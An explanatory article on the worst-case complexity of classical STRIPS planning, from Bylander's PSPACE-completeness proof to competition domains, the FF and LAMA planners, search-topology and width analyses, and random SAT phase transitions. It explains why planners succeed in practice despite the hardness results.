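# Worst-case hardness of planning and what planners and AI agents solve in practice

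## What a planning task is and what its hardness proofs say

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. A program that does this is called a planner. Typical problems include delivering parcels, stacking blocks and solving puzzles, but the methods are meant to work on any problem written in the planner's input language.

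Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even when the actions are very simple. That places planning among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and almost nobody expects a fast method that solves every planning task. Yet planners regularly find plans of hundreds of steps, and since 2025 language models have found them too. Why do planners succeed at a problem proved to be this hard, and does the proof limit what an AI agent could plan? Bylander wrote that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations", so a theory that requires them cannot explain intelligence. But he also accepted a method that solves most tasks and fails on some as a legitimate way around the problem. How far either remark holds depends on exactly what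 he proved.

### Facts, actions and plans

Most of the theory uses STRIPS, a language named after a 1971 program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) gives the current compact definition. A task consists of a finite set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state (the facts that are true at the start) and a goal (the facts that must be true at the end). A state is the set of facts that hold at some moment; all other facts are false. Each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. It can be applied in a state s if s contains all its preconditions. Applying it removes the facts it deletes from s and then inserts the facts it adds, so the resulting state is (s \ deletes) ∪ adds.

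Here is a delivery task with three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | truck at depot, parcel at depot | parcel in truck | parcel at depot |
| drive | truck at depot | truck at shop | truck at depot |
| unload | truck at shop, parcel in truck | parcel at shop | parcel in truck |

At the start the truck and the parcel are at the depot, and the goal is "parcel at shop". The plan is to load the parcel, drive to the shop and unload. If the truck drives off empty, no action can bring it back, which leaves the task in a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. The task's five facts allow 2^5 = 32 conceivable states, but only five of them can be reached from the start. A task with 300 facts has about 10^90 conceivable states, although its description may fill only a few pages.

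If a fourth action lets the truck return to the depot, then drive, return, load, drive, unload is a valid plan of five steps, while the shortest plan still has three. Satisficing planning accepts either plan. Optimal planning must find the three-step plan and, in effect, establish that two steps are not enough. Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no questions, so Bylander posed the two problems as "does a plan exist?" and "does a plan with at most k actions exist?". Both are PSPACE-complete for STRIPS as a whole, but in simpler languages their complexity can differ. If every action has one precondition and adds one fact, with no negations and no deletes, a computer can quickly decide whether a plan exists, but the question about k actions is NP-complete. The k-action question is hard because one intermediate fact may help towards several goals, and picking the smallest useful set of intermediate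 facts is a hard combinatorial problem.

### NP and PSPACE

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with infinitely many instances, and an algorithm for the problem must answer every instance correctly. "Does this STRIPS task have a plan?" is a problem, and the parcel task is one instance of it. Theorists measure the time or memory an algorithm needs as a function of the instance's size, n, and consider the algorithm efficient if this amount grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n^2 or n^3. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

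NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to n true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but finding one that works may mean trying all 2^n assignments.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such an algorithm can run for exponential time, because n bits of memory have 2^n possible contents and a machine can go through all of them before it has to repeat one. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, since an algorithm can try candidate proofs one at a time, reusing the same memory. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated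 into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

Researchers generally believe that P, NP and PSPACE are different classes, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE, as Bylander points out in a footnote. "Provably intractable" is therefore shorthand for "intractable unless a widely held conjecture is false".

### Bylander's proof

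Planning is in PSPACE even though a plan may be far too long to store in polynomial space. With n facts there are 2^n states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2^n steps. The algorithm Bylander uses checks whether a plan exists without storing it. To check whether state T is reachable from state S in at most N steps, it tries every state M as a midpoint and checks whether M is reachable from S in N/2 steps and T from M in N/2 steps. It splits each of these checks the same way until N is 1, when it only has to look for a single action. Halving 2^n down to 1 takes n rounds, so the algorithm stores about n midpoints of n bits each at any moment. Its memory use therefore grows only polynomially with n, but its running time can grow exponentially.

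For the other half, Bylander started from a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. It has a tape divided into squares with one symbol in each, a head that sits on one square, a finite set of internal states, and rules such as "in state q, on reading x, write y, move right and switch to state r". Limit the tape to m squares. The planning task then has facts of four kinds: in(i, x), symbol x is in square i; at(i, q), the head is on square i in state q; do(i, q, x), the machine is in the middle of carrying out the rule for q and x on square i; and accept. Each rule, at each square, becomes three actions:

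- if at(i, q) and in(i, x) hold, add do(i, q, x) and delete at(i, q);
- if do(i, q, x) and in(i, x) hold, add in(i, y) and delete in(i, x);
- if do(i, q, x) and in(i, y) hold, add at(i+1, r) and delete do(i, q, x).

One more type of action adds "accept" when the machine stops in an accepting state, and "accept" is the goal. The initial state encodes the machine's input. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts that input. The translation takes little computation, since 100 squares and 20 rules give roughly 6,000 actions. A fast test for plan existence would therefore give a fast way to answer every question that a machine with polynomial memory can answer.

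The tasks this translation produces are very different from parcel delivery. A deterministic machine has only one legal move at a time, so exactly one action applies at each step and the planner never has a choice. The difficulty comes entirely from how long the machine runs and whether we can find out where it ends up faster than by running it.

### How simple the actions can be

Each of those actions has at most two preconditions and two effects (facts added or deleted), so planning remains PSPACE-complete under that restriction. Bylander then identified restrictions that make planning easier. His version of the language also allows negative preconditions, which require a fact to be false.

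| Restriction on the actions | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| two positive preconditions, two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| any number of preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| one precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete |
| no deletes | NP-complete |
| any number of positive preconditions, one effect | polynomial |
| one precondition, fixed number of goals | polynomial |
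| no preconditions | polynomial |

Deletes make a large difference. Without them, a state can only grow, so a shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts. The plan is then a short proof that a computer can check, which puts the problem in NP. The problem is still hard because adding a fact may block an action that needs the fact to be false, and Bylander used those conflicts to encode SAT.

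He left open the complexity of planning when actions have one effect and a small fixed number of preconditions, and guessed that it would rise step by step with that number. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw showed in 2014 that planning is already PSPACE-complete with two preconditions and one effect. The case of one precondition and one effect is still open. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues took it up in February 2026 in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. The problem is known to be NP-hard, and the main question is whether its shortest plans can become exponentially long. If their length always stays polynomial, the plan is again a checkable proof and the problem is NP-complete.

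Their evidence points towards short plans. Using a SAT solver, they showed that the longest shortest plan has 29 actions over five facts and 39 over six, where the conceivable maximums are 31 and 63. The run for six facts took about two weeks on one processor core. For seven facts they found a shortest plan of 50 actions but could not show that it is the longest. Three sizes are too few to show much about how plan length grows. They also prove a general bound for tasks that meet a mild condition, but it excludes only about a quarter of all states from a shortest plan, so the length could still be exponential. When they asked DeepSeek, a language model, to complete the proof, it produced an argument for a cubic bound that relied on a claim contradicted by a four-fact example in their own paper.

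### A plan too long to write down

In full STRIPS, exponentially long plans are easy to construct. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, use a binary counter. Take n facts x1 to xn, one for each bit of a number, all false at the start. For each i there is one action a_i. It requires that bit i is 0 and that all lower bits are 1, and it sets bit i to 1 and all lower bits to 0. This is what happens when one adds 1 to a binary number, carry included. With three bits, the plan for counting from 0 to 7 is

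a1, a2, a1, a3, a1, a2, a1.

Every action raises the number by exactly one, so getting from 0 to 2^n − 1 takes 2^n − 1 steps. With 50 bits, the task has 50 actions and fits on a few sheets of paper, but its only plan has about 10^15 steps. A machine writing a million steps a second would need more than 35 years to write it down. A variant that counts in Gray code, where consecutive numbers differ in a single bit, needs just as many steps, and each of its actions has only one effect.

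The counter's plan is easy to find, since only one action applies at each step. The only difficulty is writing it out in full, though a person can describe it in a sentence. Other STRIPS tasks probably have only enormous plans with no usable short description. *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) shows that if every solvable STRIPS task had some plan with a short description that a computer could step through and verify in polynomial time, NP would equal PSPACE, which is considered unlikely.

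Bäckström and Jonsson remark that nobody expects a robot or an industrial plant to need an exponentially long plan. But computer chips run through very long sequences of steps in a short time, and an engineer may need to know whether a chip can ever reach a forbidden state.

### Why almost everything comes out PSPACE-complete

Planning researchers have often found the complexity results disappointing or irrelevant, and Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) express some sympathy for this view in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*. Planning in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete even though the language is so restricted that many simple problems are awkward to express in it. Planning in much richer languages is also PSPACE-complete, yet most of the field's benchmark domains are NP-complete or easier.

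They explain that a planning task is a compact description of a graph, in which states are nodes, actions are edges, and a plan is a path. The graph can be exponentially larger than the description, and so can the shortest path through it. Any language that can describe such graphs is PSPACE-complete because of its longest paths, whatever else it can or cannot express, and even if no application ever has a solution that long. They add that planning remains only PSPACE-complete even when each action is so powerful that working out its effect is itself a PSPACE-complete problem. Plain STRIPS is also PSPACE-complete, so the classification gives little information about either language.

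Bäckström and Jonsson changed how the size of a planning task is measured. Suppose someone asks for a plan of at most L steps. L is ordinarily written in digits, so a task can allow a million steps using only seven digits. Bäckström and Jonsson instead wrote L as a row of L marks, so the input grows with the length of the plan requested. On this measure, STRIPS planning drops to NP-complete, which is still hard in the worst case. This measure is arguably more relevant to a planner or an agent that has to carry out each step, because it could never execute exponentially long plans anyway.

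In *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson later asked how much time planning takes, rather than which complexity class it belongs to. They rely on two conjectures about SAT. The exponential time hypothesis is that any algorithm for SAT with three variables per clause needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. Its strong form is, roughly, that no algorithm for SAT with longer clauses does substantially better than trying all 2^n assignments. For tasks with v facts and a number of actions polynomial in v, they show that time close to 2^v is enough to find even an optimal plan. If the strong hypothesis holds, time appreciably below 2^v is not enough in the worst case, even if each action has only one effect.

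Deciding whether a plan exists takes about as long, at worst, as solving a SAT formula with the same number of variables, although the first problem is PSPACE-complete and the second is NP-complete. They cite Richard Stearns, who said in his Turing Award lecture that there is "no reason to believe" that PSPACE-complete problems take more time than NP-complete ones. They also show that every restriction Bylander classified as NP-complete or PSPACE-complete needs exponential time in the number of variables if the exponential time hypothesis holds, except for one case that relies on a similar conjecture about a different problem. For running time, the important distinction in Bylander's classification is between the polynomial cases and the hard ones.

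The comparison with SAT holds only for deciding whether a solution exists. A satisfying assignment for n variables has n bits, whereas a plan for a task with v binary variables may have 2^v − 1 steps. For one class of planning tasks, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists, even though the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

### The language, the domain and the single task

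The hardness theorem means that if P and PSPACE differ, every algorithm that answers correctly on all STRIPS tasks will exceed any given polynomial time bound on some of them.

The theorem applies only to algorithms that cover the whole planning language, including translated Turing machines that would never come up in a warehouse. A planner that gives up or runs forever on those tasks can be fast on others without contradicting the theorem. The tasks also have to grow without limit, because there are only finitely many tasks with at most 300 facts, and an absurdly large lookup table could answer them all. The hard tasks may also differ from one algorithm to the next. One planner may finish in a second where another gets stuck, and running the two side by side solves more tasks than either alone. But the pair is itself a single algorithm, so the theorem also applies to it, and there must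 be tasks that are hard for the pair, possibly quite different ones.

A complexity class can describe a planning language or a domain, which is a family of tasks with the same kinds of action. A domain's complexity may be far below that of the language in which people write it. For example, parcel delivery with one truck, unlimited fuel and two-way roads is a STRIPS domain that a planner can solve quickly by delivering the parcels one at a time. Bylander mentions the blocks world, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. Putting every block on the table and building the goal stacks from the bottom up always works and takes little computation. Finding a shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, even though the language is still STRIPS.

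A single task has no complexity class. For the parcel task above, there is a program that prints "load, drive, unload" and stops. For any other task, however hard, there is a program that prints its plan or prints "unsolvable", though nobody may know which program that is. Every existing planner may fail on the task, but that is a fact about current planners, and we learn it by running them.

Claims that a system "solves PSPACE-hard benchmarks" confuse the hardness of a planning language with the hardness of a domain or of particular tasks written in it. Suppose a program solves 180 of 200 delivery tasks written in STRIPS. The PSPACE-completeness result is about STRIPS planning in general, and the delivery domain may be solvable in polynomial time. The 200 tasks are a finite list that somebody chose, perhaps so that existing planners could solve them. Even if the domain is PSPACE-complete,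 the chosen tasks may all be easy. Solving 180 of them could still be impressive, but one would have to judge that by how other solvers do on the same tasks. Likewise, if the program had failed on 180 of the 200, the theorem would not explain the failure.

### Worst case, average case, typical case

A made-up example helps distinguish these three. Suppose a domain has 2^20 tasks (a little over a million) of a certain size, and a planner takes a century on each of 16 tasks and one second on each of the others.

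The algorithm's worst-case running time at this size is a century. If every efficient algorithm has such exceptions at larger and larger sizes, the domain is hard in the worst case, even though the exceptions are so few.

Average-case claims need a probability distribution over tasks. If every task is equally likely, the chance of drawing one of the 16 bad ones is 1 in 65,536, so a depot that drew 1,000 tasks a year would meet one about every 65 years. Under this distribution, the domain is not hard on average. To be hard on average, it would have to make every efficient algorithm fail on a substantial share of the million tasks, say half. The planner's mean running time is a misleading measure of this because the 16 bad tasks raise it to over 13 hours, though almost no other task takes that long. Modern cryptography depends on this stronger kind of hardness, in the form of one-way functions,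 but a proof of PSPACE-completeness does not establish it.

Typical-case performance is performance on the tasks that actually arise, and real depots do not draw tasks at random. One depot's road layout may rule out all 16 bad tasks, so that the planner never takes more than a second, while another's may produce only bad tasks. The theorem and the planner are the same for both depots, so the difference can be found only by examining how each depot's tasks are generated.

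Bylander thought planning might still be tractable on average, despite his worst-case hardness results. He observed that NP-complete problems seem to be hard only in narrow ranges, though there was little comparable research on PSPACE-complete problems. He also noted that, under certain assumptions about the distribution of tasks, most STRIPS tasks can be solved efficiently. He expected research on general-purpose planning to divide into many special-purpose problems, each with its own methods.

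## Competition domains and how heuristic search solves them

Planning research took a different course from the one Bylander expected. Since 1998, researchers have compared planners at the International Planning Competition, where one program has to handle every domain the organisers choose, without advice on how to solve any of the tasks. Domains in the early competitions included parcel delivery, elevator control, a solitaire card game and ground traffic at an airport.

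Most of the successful planners solved an easier version of the task, in which actions never make a fact false, and used the length of its solution to guide the search for a real plan. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2011, first published in 2005), Hoffmann counts 12 such planners among the 13 satisficing entrants of 2004.

### A delivery task by hand

A truck and parcel A are at a depot, and parcel B is at a shop. The goal is to have A at the shop and B at the depot. The truck can drive in both directions and load or unload parcels at either place. The shortest plan has six actions: load A, drive to the shop, unload A, load B, drive back, unload B.

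A forward search starts from the initial state, finds the states that the applicable actions lead to, and continues from one of them. Here the truck can load A or drive off empty. A person sees at once that loading should come first, but a planner needs a heuristic to choose between them, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal.

The delete relaxation is the planning task with all delete effects removed. A truck that drives from the depot to the shop is then at both places. Since facts only accumulate, the planner can apply every applicable action at once in each round and record the round in which each fact first appears.

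| Round | New facts | Actions that add them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | truck at depot, A at depot, B at shop | none (initial state) |
| 1 | A in truck, truck at shop | load A, drive to shop |
| 2 | A at shop, B in truck | unload A, load B |
| 3 | B at depot | unload B |

After round 3 both goals hold, and the planner works backwards to pick out the actions it needs. To get B to the depot, the plan must unload B there, so it must first load B, which requires driving the truck to the shop. To get A to the shop, the plan must load A, make the same drive, and unload A. This gives a relaxed plan of five actions: load A, drive to the shop, unload A, load B, unload B. The planner uses the plan's length, 5, as its estimate for the initial state. The true distance is 6. The relaxed plan leaves out the return trip because, in the relaxed problem, the truck is still at the depot after it drives to the shop.

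Hoffmann and Nebel's *The FF Planning System* (2011, first published in 2001) proves that this computation takes polynomial time. Without deletes, no action can interfere with another, so the planner never has to revise a choice as it works backward. Each round before the last also makes at least one new action applicable, so there are no more rounds than actions. But the method does not always find the shortest relaxed plan, whose length researchers call h+. Bylander had already shown that computing h+ is NP-hard. In the delivery task h+ is also 5, since each parcel needs one load and one unload action and the truck must drive at least once.

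An earlier planner, HSP, used the same relaxation but estimated the number of actions for each goal separately and added the results. Suppose two goals take one action each, and both actions need the same preparatory step. Three actions are enough, but HSP counts the preparatory step twice and estimates 4. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, extracts a relaxed plan, which includes the shared step only once, and estimates 3.

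The planner uses these estimates to choose the truck's first move. If the truck loads A, the new relaxed plan has four actions. If it drives off empty, the relaxed plan still has five, because the truck must come back for A. FF therefore chooses to load A.

### Enforced hill-climbing and its successors

Ordinary hill-climbing moves to a neighbouring state with a better estimate and stops when there is none. In the delivery task it would stop after loading A, when the estimate is 4. Driving to the shop leaves the estimate at 4, since the truck will now have to drive back with B, and unloading A raises it to 5.

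FF uses a variant called enforced hill-climbing. When no neighbour is better, it searches all states two actions away, then three, and so on, until it finds one with a strictly lower estimate. Driving to the shop and unloading A lowers the estimate to 3, so FF commits to both actions and starts again from there.

| Latest action | FF's estimate | True distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 6 |
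| load A | 4 | 5 |
| drive to shop | 4 | 4 |
| unload A | 3 | 3 |
| load B | 2 | 2 |
| drive to depot | 1 | 1 |
| unload B | 0 | 0 |

To save time, FF considers only "helpful" actions, roughly those that could start the relaxed plan. Enforced hill-climbing never backtracks, so it can get trapped in a dead end. If it fails, FF starts over with a slower search that can return to any state it has reached. FF was the most successful fully automatic planner at the 2000 competition.

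LAMA, which Richter and Westphal describe in *The LAMA Planner* (2010), won the satisficing track in 2008 and 2011. It adds a second estimate based on landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan, such as "B in truck" in the delivery task. LAMA alternates between exploring the state with the best FF estimate and the state with the fewest landmarks still to reach, so one misleading estimate is less likely to slow the search. Once it has a plan, it keeps looking for better ones until time runs out. Scorpion Maidu, the satisficing winner of 2023, combines this kind of search with a technique based on width, a measure explained below. DecStar won that year's track for finding plans quickly. It looks for components that interact only through a central one, so it can avoid listing every combination of their states.

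### How hard the domains are

Bylander's theorem is about STRIPS as a whole, so it doesn't establish how hard the competition domains are. Helmert worked this out for the first four competitions, held from 1998 to 2004, in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (2006). The table shows most of his results.

| Domains | Finding some plan | Finding a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot carries balls), Movie, Schedule (machining), power supply restoration, dining philosophers | polynomial | polynomial |
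| Logistics, blocks world, Grid, Depots, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite, Zenotravel, elevators without special passengers | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel), Freecell (solitaire), elevators with access rules | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Pipesworld (oil products in pipelines) | NP-hard, possibly harder | NP-hard, possibly harder |
| Airport, deadlocks in communicating programs | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |

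In Logistics, trucks and aircraft carry parcels within and between cities. Fuel is unlimited, so delivering the parcels one at a time works here as well. A shortest plan has to combine trips. Helmert (2013), in *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (first published in 2001), proves that finding such a plan is hard even for one truck with unlimited capacity and direct roads between all places. Suppose the truck must take one parcel from town X to town Y, one from Y to Z and one from Z to X. It has to visit one of the towns twice, whatever the order. With many towns and parcels, picking the smallest set of towns to visit twice is a known NP-complete problem.

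In the Mystery domain, each place has a limited stock of fuel, and a truck uses one unit of it whenever it leaves. If every place has one unit and the truck starts with a parcel for each of the other places, it must visit them all without leaving any place twice. A plan exists exactly when the road map contains a route from the truck's starting place that visits each place once, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete. Helmert suggests that a fuel limit makes planning harder because it caps the length of the plan, so finding any plan becomes much like finding a shortest one.

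The Airport domain is harder still. Aircraft move along taxiways divided into segments, and safety rules keep them from standing too close together. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) shows that a suitable airport can reproduce a PSPACE-complete puzzle about sliding tokens on a graph, and that some Airport tasks need exponentially many moves. The proof uses airports designed to encode the puzzle, whereas some of the competition's tasks use real data from Munich Airport. FF does fairly well on the competition's Airport tasks, which according to Hoffmann hardly reflect the domain's worst cases.

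The deadlock tasks show even more clearly how much difficulty depends on the choice of tasks. Finding a deadlock in an arbitrary system of communicating programs is PSPACE-complete. The 2004 competition used two special families of such systems, one of them the dining philosophers, in which only the number of philosophers varies. For any number of philosophers, a shortest plan has each philosopher make two moves, after which all of them are waiting for a fork and none can continue.

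Polynomial complexity does not guarantee that a general-purpose planner will do well either. In power supply restoration, a planner opens and closes switches to route electricity around faulty lines. A simple greedy procedure finds a shortest plan, yet the domain was very challenging for the leading planners of the time. For Schedule, Helmert's polynomial method for finding shortest plans has a running time that grows roughly as n^614,400, and he does not present it as practical.

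A polynomial method can solve Logistics tasks, so they need not be hard, but FF does not use that method. We still need to explain why FF's search, guided only by relaxed plans, works so well on these tasks.

### Dead ends, local minima and plateaus

Hoffmann looked for three obstacles that a search can meet when it uses h+ as its estimate. He proved results for 30 domains, including all those of the first four competitions.

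- An unrecognised dead end is a state from which no real plan exists although a relaxed plan does. In Mystery, a truck may have burned fuel it still needs, but in the relaxation fuel never runs out.
- A local minimum is a region of equal estimates that a search can leave only by first moving to states that look worse.
- A plateau, which Hoffmann calls a bench, is a region of equal estimates from which a search can reach a better state without passing through a worse one, though it may have to look for the way.

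He found that 24 of the 30 domains have no unrecognised dead ends. In 17 of these, the number of steps needed to reach an exit from a local minimum has a constant limit, meaning one that is the same for every task in the domain, however large. An exit is a state with the original estimate and a better neighbour. Of the 17 domains, 13 have no local minima. Plateaus also have a constant limit in 12 of the 17, and in Logistics that limit is 1.

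In Logistics, h+ has no local minima because it never rises along a shortest plan. The proof, in outline, starts with any action that begins a shortest real plan. That action also belongs to some shortest relaxed plan, because loading, driving or unloading is useful for the same reasons in both. After the truck carries out the action, the rest of the relaxed plan usually still works, and h+ falls by one. If the action deleted a fact that the rest needs, the planner can replace that action in the relaxed plan with the one that undoes it, so h+ stays the same. In the delivery task, for example, when the truck drove to the shop, the return trip replaced that drive in the relaxed plan and the estimate stayed at 4.

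These limits make enforced hill-climbing polynomial. Let c be the constant limit on the distance to an exit, and b the largest number of actions applicable in any state. From an exit, one more action leads to a better state, so the breadth-first search never has to go deeper than c + 1 actions. It generates at most

b + b² + … + b^(c+1)

states, which is polynomial in the size of the task because c is fixed. Each such search lowers h+ by at least 1, so the number of searches is at most the value of h+ in the initial state. That value cannot exceed the number of actions, since a shortest relaxed plan never uses an action twice. And without unrecognised dead ends, the search cannot commit itself to a state from which there is no way to the goal. A Logistics task with 100 applicable actions per state and an initial h+ of 300 would need at most 300 × 10,100 states, or about three million, a minute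 fraction of the conceivable ones.

A constant limit can still be too large to be useful, as in the dining philosophers domain, where Hoffmann proved a limit of 31. Even with two applicable actions per state, a search 32 actions deep could generate more than eight billion states. Dining philosophers is the only one of the 12 domains in which FF does not excel.

The blocks world with a robot arm has a simple polynomial-time solution method but falls outside the 12. Suppose the arm holds block C, and B stands on A. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The arm should first put C down on the table, but this raises h+ from 3 to 4, because the shortest relaxed plan stacks C onto B at once and then moves B to the table as if nothing were on top of it. With larger towers, the way out of such a local minimum can be arbitrarily long. If the domain describes each move as a single action, without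 an arm, the local minima disappear and FF becomes much faster, so the difficulty of the search depends partly on how the domain is described.

Helmert noticed that, in the competition domains of 1998 and 2000, finding any plan is NP-hard exactly where planners like FF run into unrecognised dead ends. Pipesworld, introduced in 2004, is an exception. It is NP-hard, but its solvable tasks have no dead ends, and the obstacle is local minima that can take arbitrarily long to escape. Hoffmann also constructed an NP-hard domain with no local minima, though its plateaus can be arbitrarily large. He could not determine whether an NP-hard domain can have constant limits on both local minima and plateaus. He guessed that it can, in which case a domain could be hard in the worst case and still have the most convenient kind of search space.

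All of these proofs assume that the planner uses the exact value of h+. Because h+ is NP-hard to compute, FF approximates it, so Hoffmann has not proved that FF runs in polynomial time on the 12 domains. FF's relaxed plans can be longer than necessary. If ten parcels and ten trucks are at the same place and all the parcels have the same destination, the shortest relaxed plan uses one truck and 21 actions, but FF may use a separate truck for each parcel and count 30 actions.

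Hoffmann tested how much this matters by sampling states from random tasks in 20 of the domains and looking for valleys, which are states from which every route to the goal passes through a state with a worse estimate. In 11 of the 13 domains where h+ has no local minima, he sampled 230 groups of tasks and found no valley states in 220 of them. The other two domains were Tower of Hanoi and Grid, in which a robot fetches keys to open locked squares. In some groups of Grid tasks, over 60% of the sampled states lay in valleys. Hoffmann also proved that the approximation identifies exactly the same dead ends as h+. The idealised account describes the actual planner well in most of these domains, though the evidence for this is experimental.

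### Width

Lipovetzky and Geffner (2012), in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, explain the same success without estimating distances. Their procedure, iterated width, is a breadth-first search that discards almost every state it generates. The first run keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. If that run fails to find a plan, the next run keeps a state only if it makes some pair of facts true together for the first time. The run after that uses triples, and so on.

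If the only goal is to get parcel A to the shop, the first run finds no plan. It keeps the state in which the truck has loaded A and the state in which the truck has driven to the shop empty, since each contains a new fact. But when the loaded truck drives to the shop, "A in truck" and "truck at shop" have both already occurred in other states, so the search discards the resulting state. In the second run, the pair "A in truck, truck at shop" is new, so the search keeps that state and completes the plan by unloading A.

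The width of a task is the smallest number w for which there is a chain of fact sets, each with at most w facts, that leads from the initial state to the goal in the following way. The first set holds at the start. Every shortest plan for one set becomes a shortest plan for the next by adding a single action. And every shortest plan for the last set is a shortest plan for the whole task. For parcel A the chain is

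{A at depot}, {A in truck}, {A in truck, truck at shop}, {A at shop},

so the width is at most 2. On a task of width w, the run that looks for new sets of w facts is certain to find a shortest plan. With 300 facts there are only about 45,000 single facts and pairs, so the second run keeps at most that many states. The cost rises steeply with w but stays polynomial for any fixed w.

Lipovetzky and Geffner took 37 competition domains and split every task with several goals into single-goal tasks, which gave 37,921 tasks. Iterated width solved 37% of these in its first run and another 51% in its second. Fewer than 12% needed larger sets of facts or remained unsolved. Iterated width uses no heuristic, but it solved nearly as many of these tasks as a standard heuristic search. They then used it on the original tasks, achieving one more goal at a time. This solved 819 of the 1,150 tasks, while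 the heuristic search solved 789.

These figures depend on splitting up the goals. A task with many goals can have a large width even if each goal alone has a width of 1 or 2. Achieving the goals one by one avoids this problem only when achieving an early goal does not block a later one. A truck with limited fuel, for example, could use it all on its first deliveries. The width results and Hoffmann's analysis therefore both suggest that, in the competition domains, a planner can usually make some progress within a few steps, and that this progress seldom blocks the remaining goals.

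### Were the benchmarks easy all along?

The planning researcher Jussi Rintanen argued that if most competition domains have fast solution methods, success on them may show little about planning. He found that a SAT-based planner far outperformed FF on random tasks from a hard range. Hoffmann and Nebel largely accept the premise, writing of the benchmarks then in use that "almost none of them is particularly hard". They also tested their design decisions on eight of the domains while building FF, and acknowledge that this biased the planner towards those domains.

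Hoffmann's own results give the critics more support. In all 12 domains where enforced hill-climbing with h+ is polynomial, a planner that just counts unachieved goals can also lower its count within a constant number of actions. In Logistics, delivering one more parcel takes at most 12 actions: four to bring it to the airport, four to fly it to the right city, and four to take it to its address. Helmert shows that in many domains enforced hill-climbing with this count even finds plans within a constant factor of the shortest. In Satellite, for example, each photograph needs at most six actions, so taking the photographs one at a time gives a plan at most six times as long as the shortest.

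But people find fast methods for these domains by studying them, while FF has only the list of actions to work from. Relaxed plans save it an enormous amount of search. With 100 applicable actions per state, a breadth-first search 12 actions deep could generate about 10^24 states. Guided by h+, the search in Logistics goes at most two actions deep and generates about 10^4. Helmert also points out that planners like FF did well on domains introduced after the planners were designed. He considers the benchmarks the closest available approximation to real applications, and thinks the truth lies between the critics' view and the opposite one.

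The objection seems right about hardness, since a planner or a language model that solves large Logistics tasks has solved tasks from an easy domain. FF had mixed results in the domains where finding any plan is NP-hard. It did as badly as most other planners on Mystery. It was among the best on Freecell and the elevators with access rules, but it often ran into unrecognised dead ends on the larger tasks. The objection is weaker as a judgement on the planners. They found and used the easy structure of many different domains without anyone specifying it for them, and the power supply domain shows that this does not happen automatically.

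Testing beforehand whether a new task has such a structure is hard in general. Hoffmann's first attempt at an automatic test succeeded only in two very simple domains and some tiny Logistics tasks, and its running time grew quickly. In a later paper, *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search* (2011), he proved that deciding whether a task's search space contains a local minimum under h+ is PSPACE-complete. The answer depends on which states the search can reach, and finding that out is as hard as planning. Width is no easier to determine in general. According to *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, no efficient algorithm can approximate width, even when given the only shortest plan, under the usual assumptions about complexity classes.

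A test can still be useful if its result is sometimes inconclusive. Hoffmann's 2011 paper also presents TorchLight, a program that quickly checks a task for conditions that rule out local minima. It gives strong guarantees for eight of the domains that Hoffmann had proved by hand to have no local minima. When TorchLight finds no guarantee, the task may still be easy, and the practical way to find out is to run a planner on it.

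## Randomly generated STRIPS tasks

Rintanen generated tasks at random instead of using the competition domains, so that the tasks would not get an easy structure from something like a road network or a card game. Researchers had already studied random SAT instances and found that a formula's difficulty depends largely on its ratio of clauses to variables.

### The transition in random 3-SAT

In 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or not-y or z", with three parts that are each a variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one true part. A random formula generator picks three different variables for each clause and negates each of them with probability 1/2.

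A clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, namely those that make all three of its parts false. With n variables and r clauses per variable, the expected number of satisfying assignments is therefore

2^n × (7/8)^(rn).

For 100 variables, the expected number of satisfying assignments is about five trillion with 300 clauses and 0.00002 with 600. Almost every formula with 300 clauses is satisfiable, and almost none with 600 is. The expected number drops below 1 at about 5.2 clauses per variable, but most formulas become unsatisfiable at a lower ratio, because a few formulas with very many satisfying assignments keep the average up. In experiments, about half of all formulas are satisfiable at 4.27 clauses per variable. As the number of variables grows, the range of ratios in which the outcome is uncertain narrows. Researchers call this a phase transition, after the way water turns to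 ice within a narrow range of temperatures.

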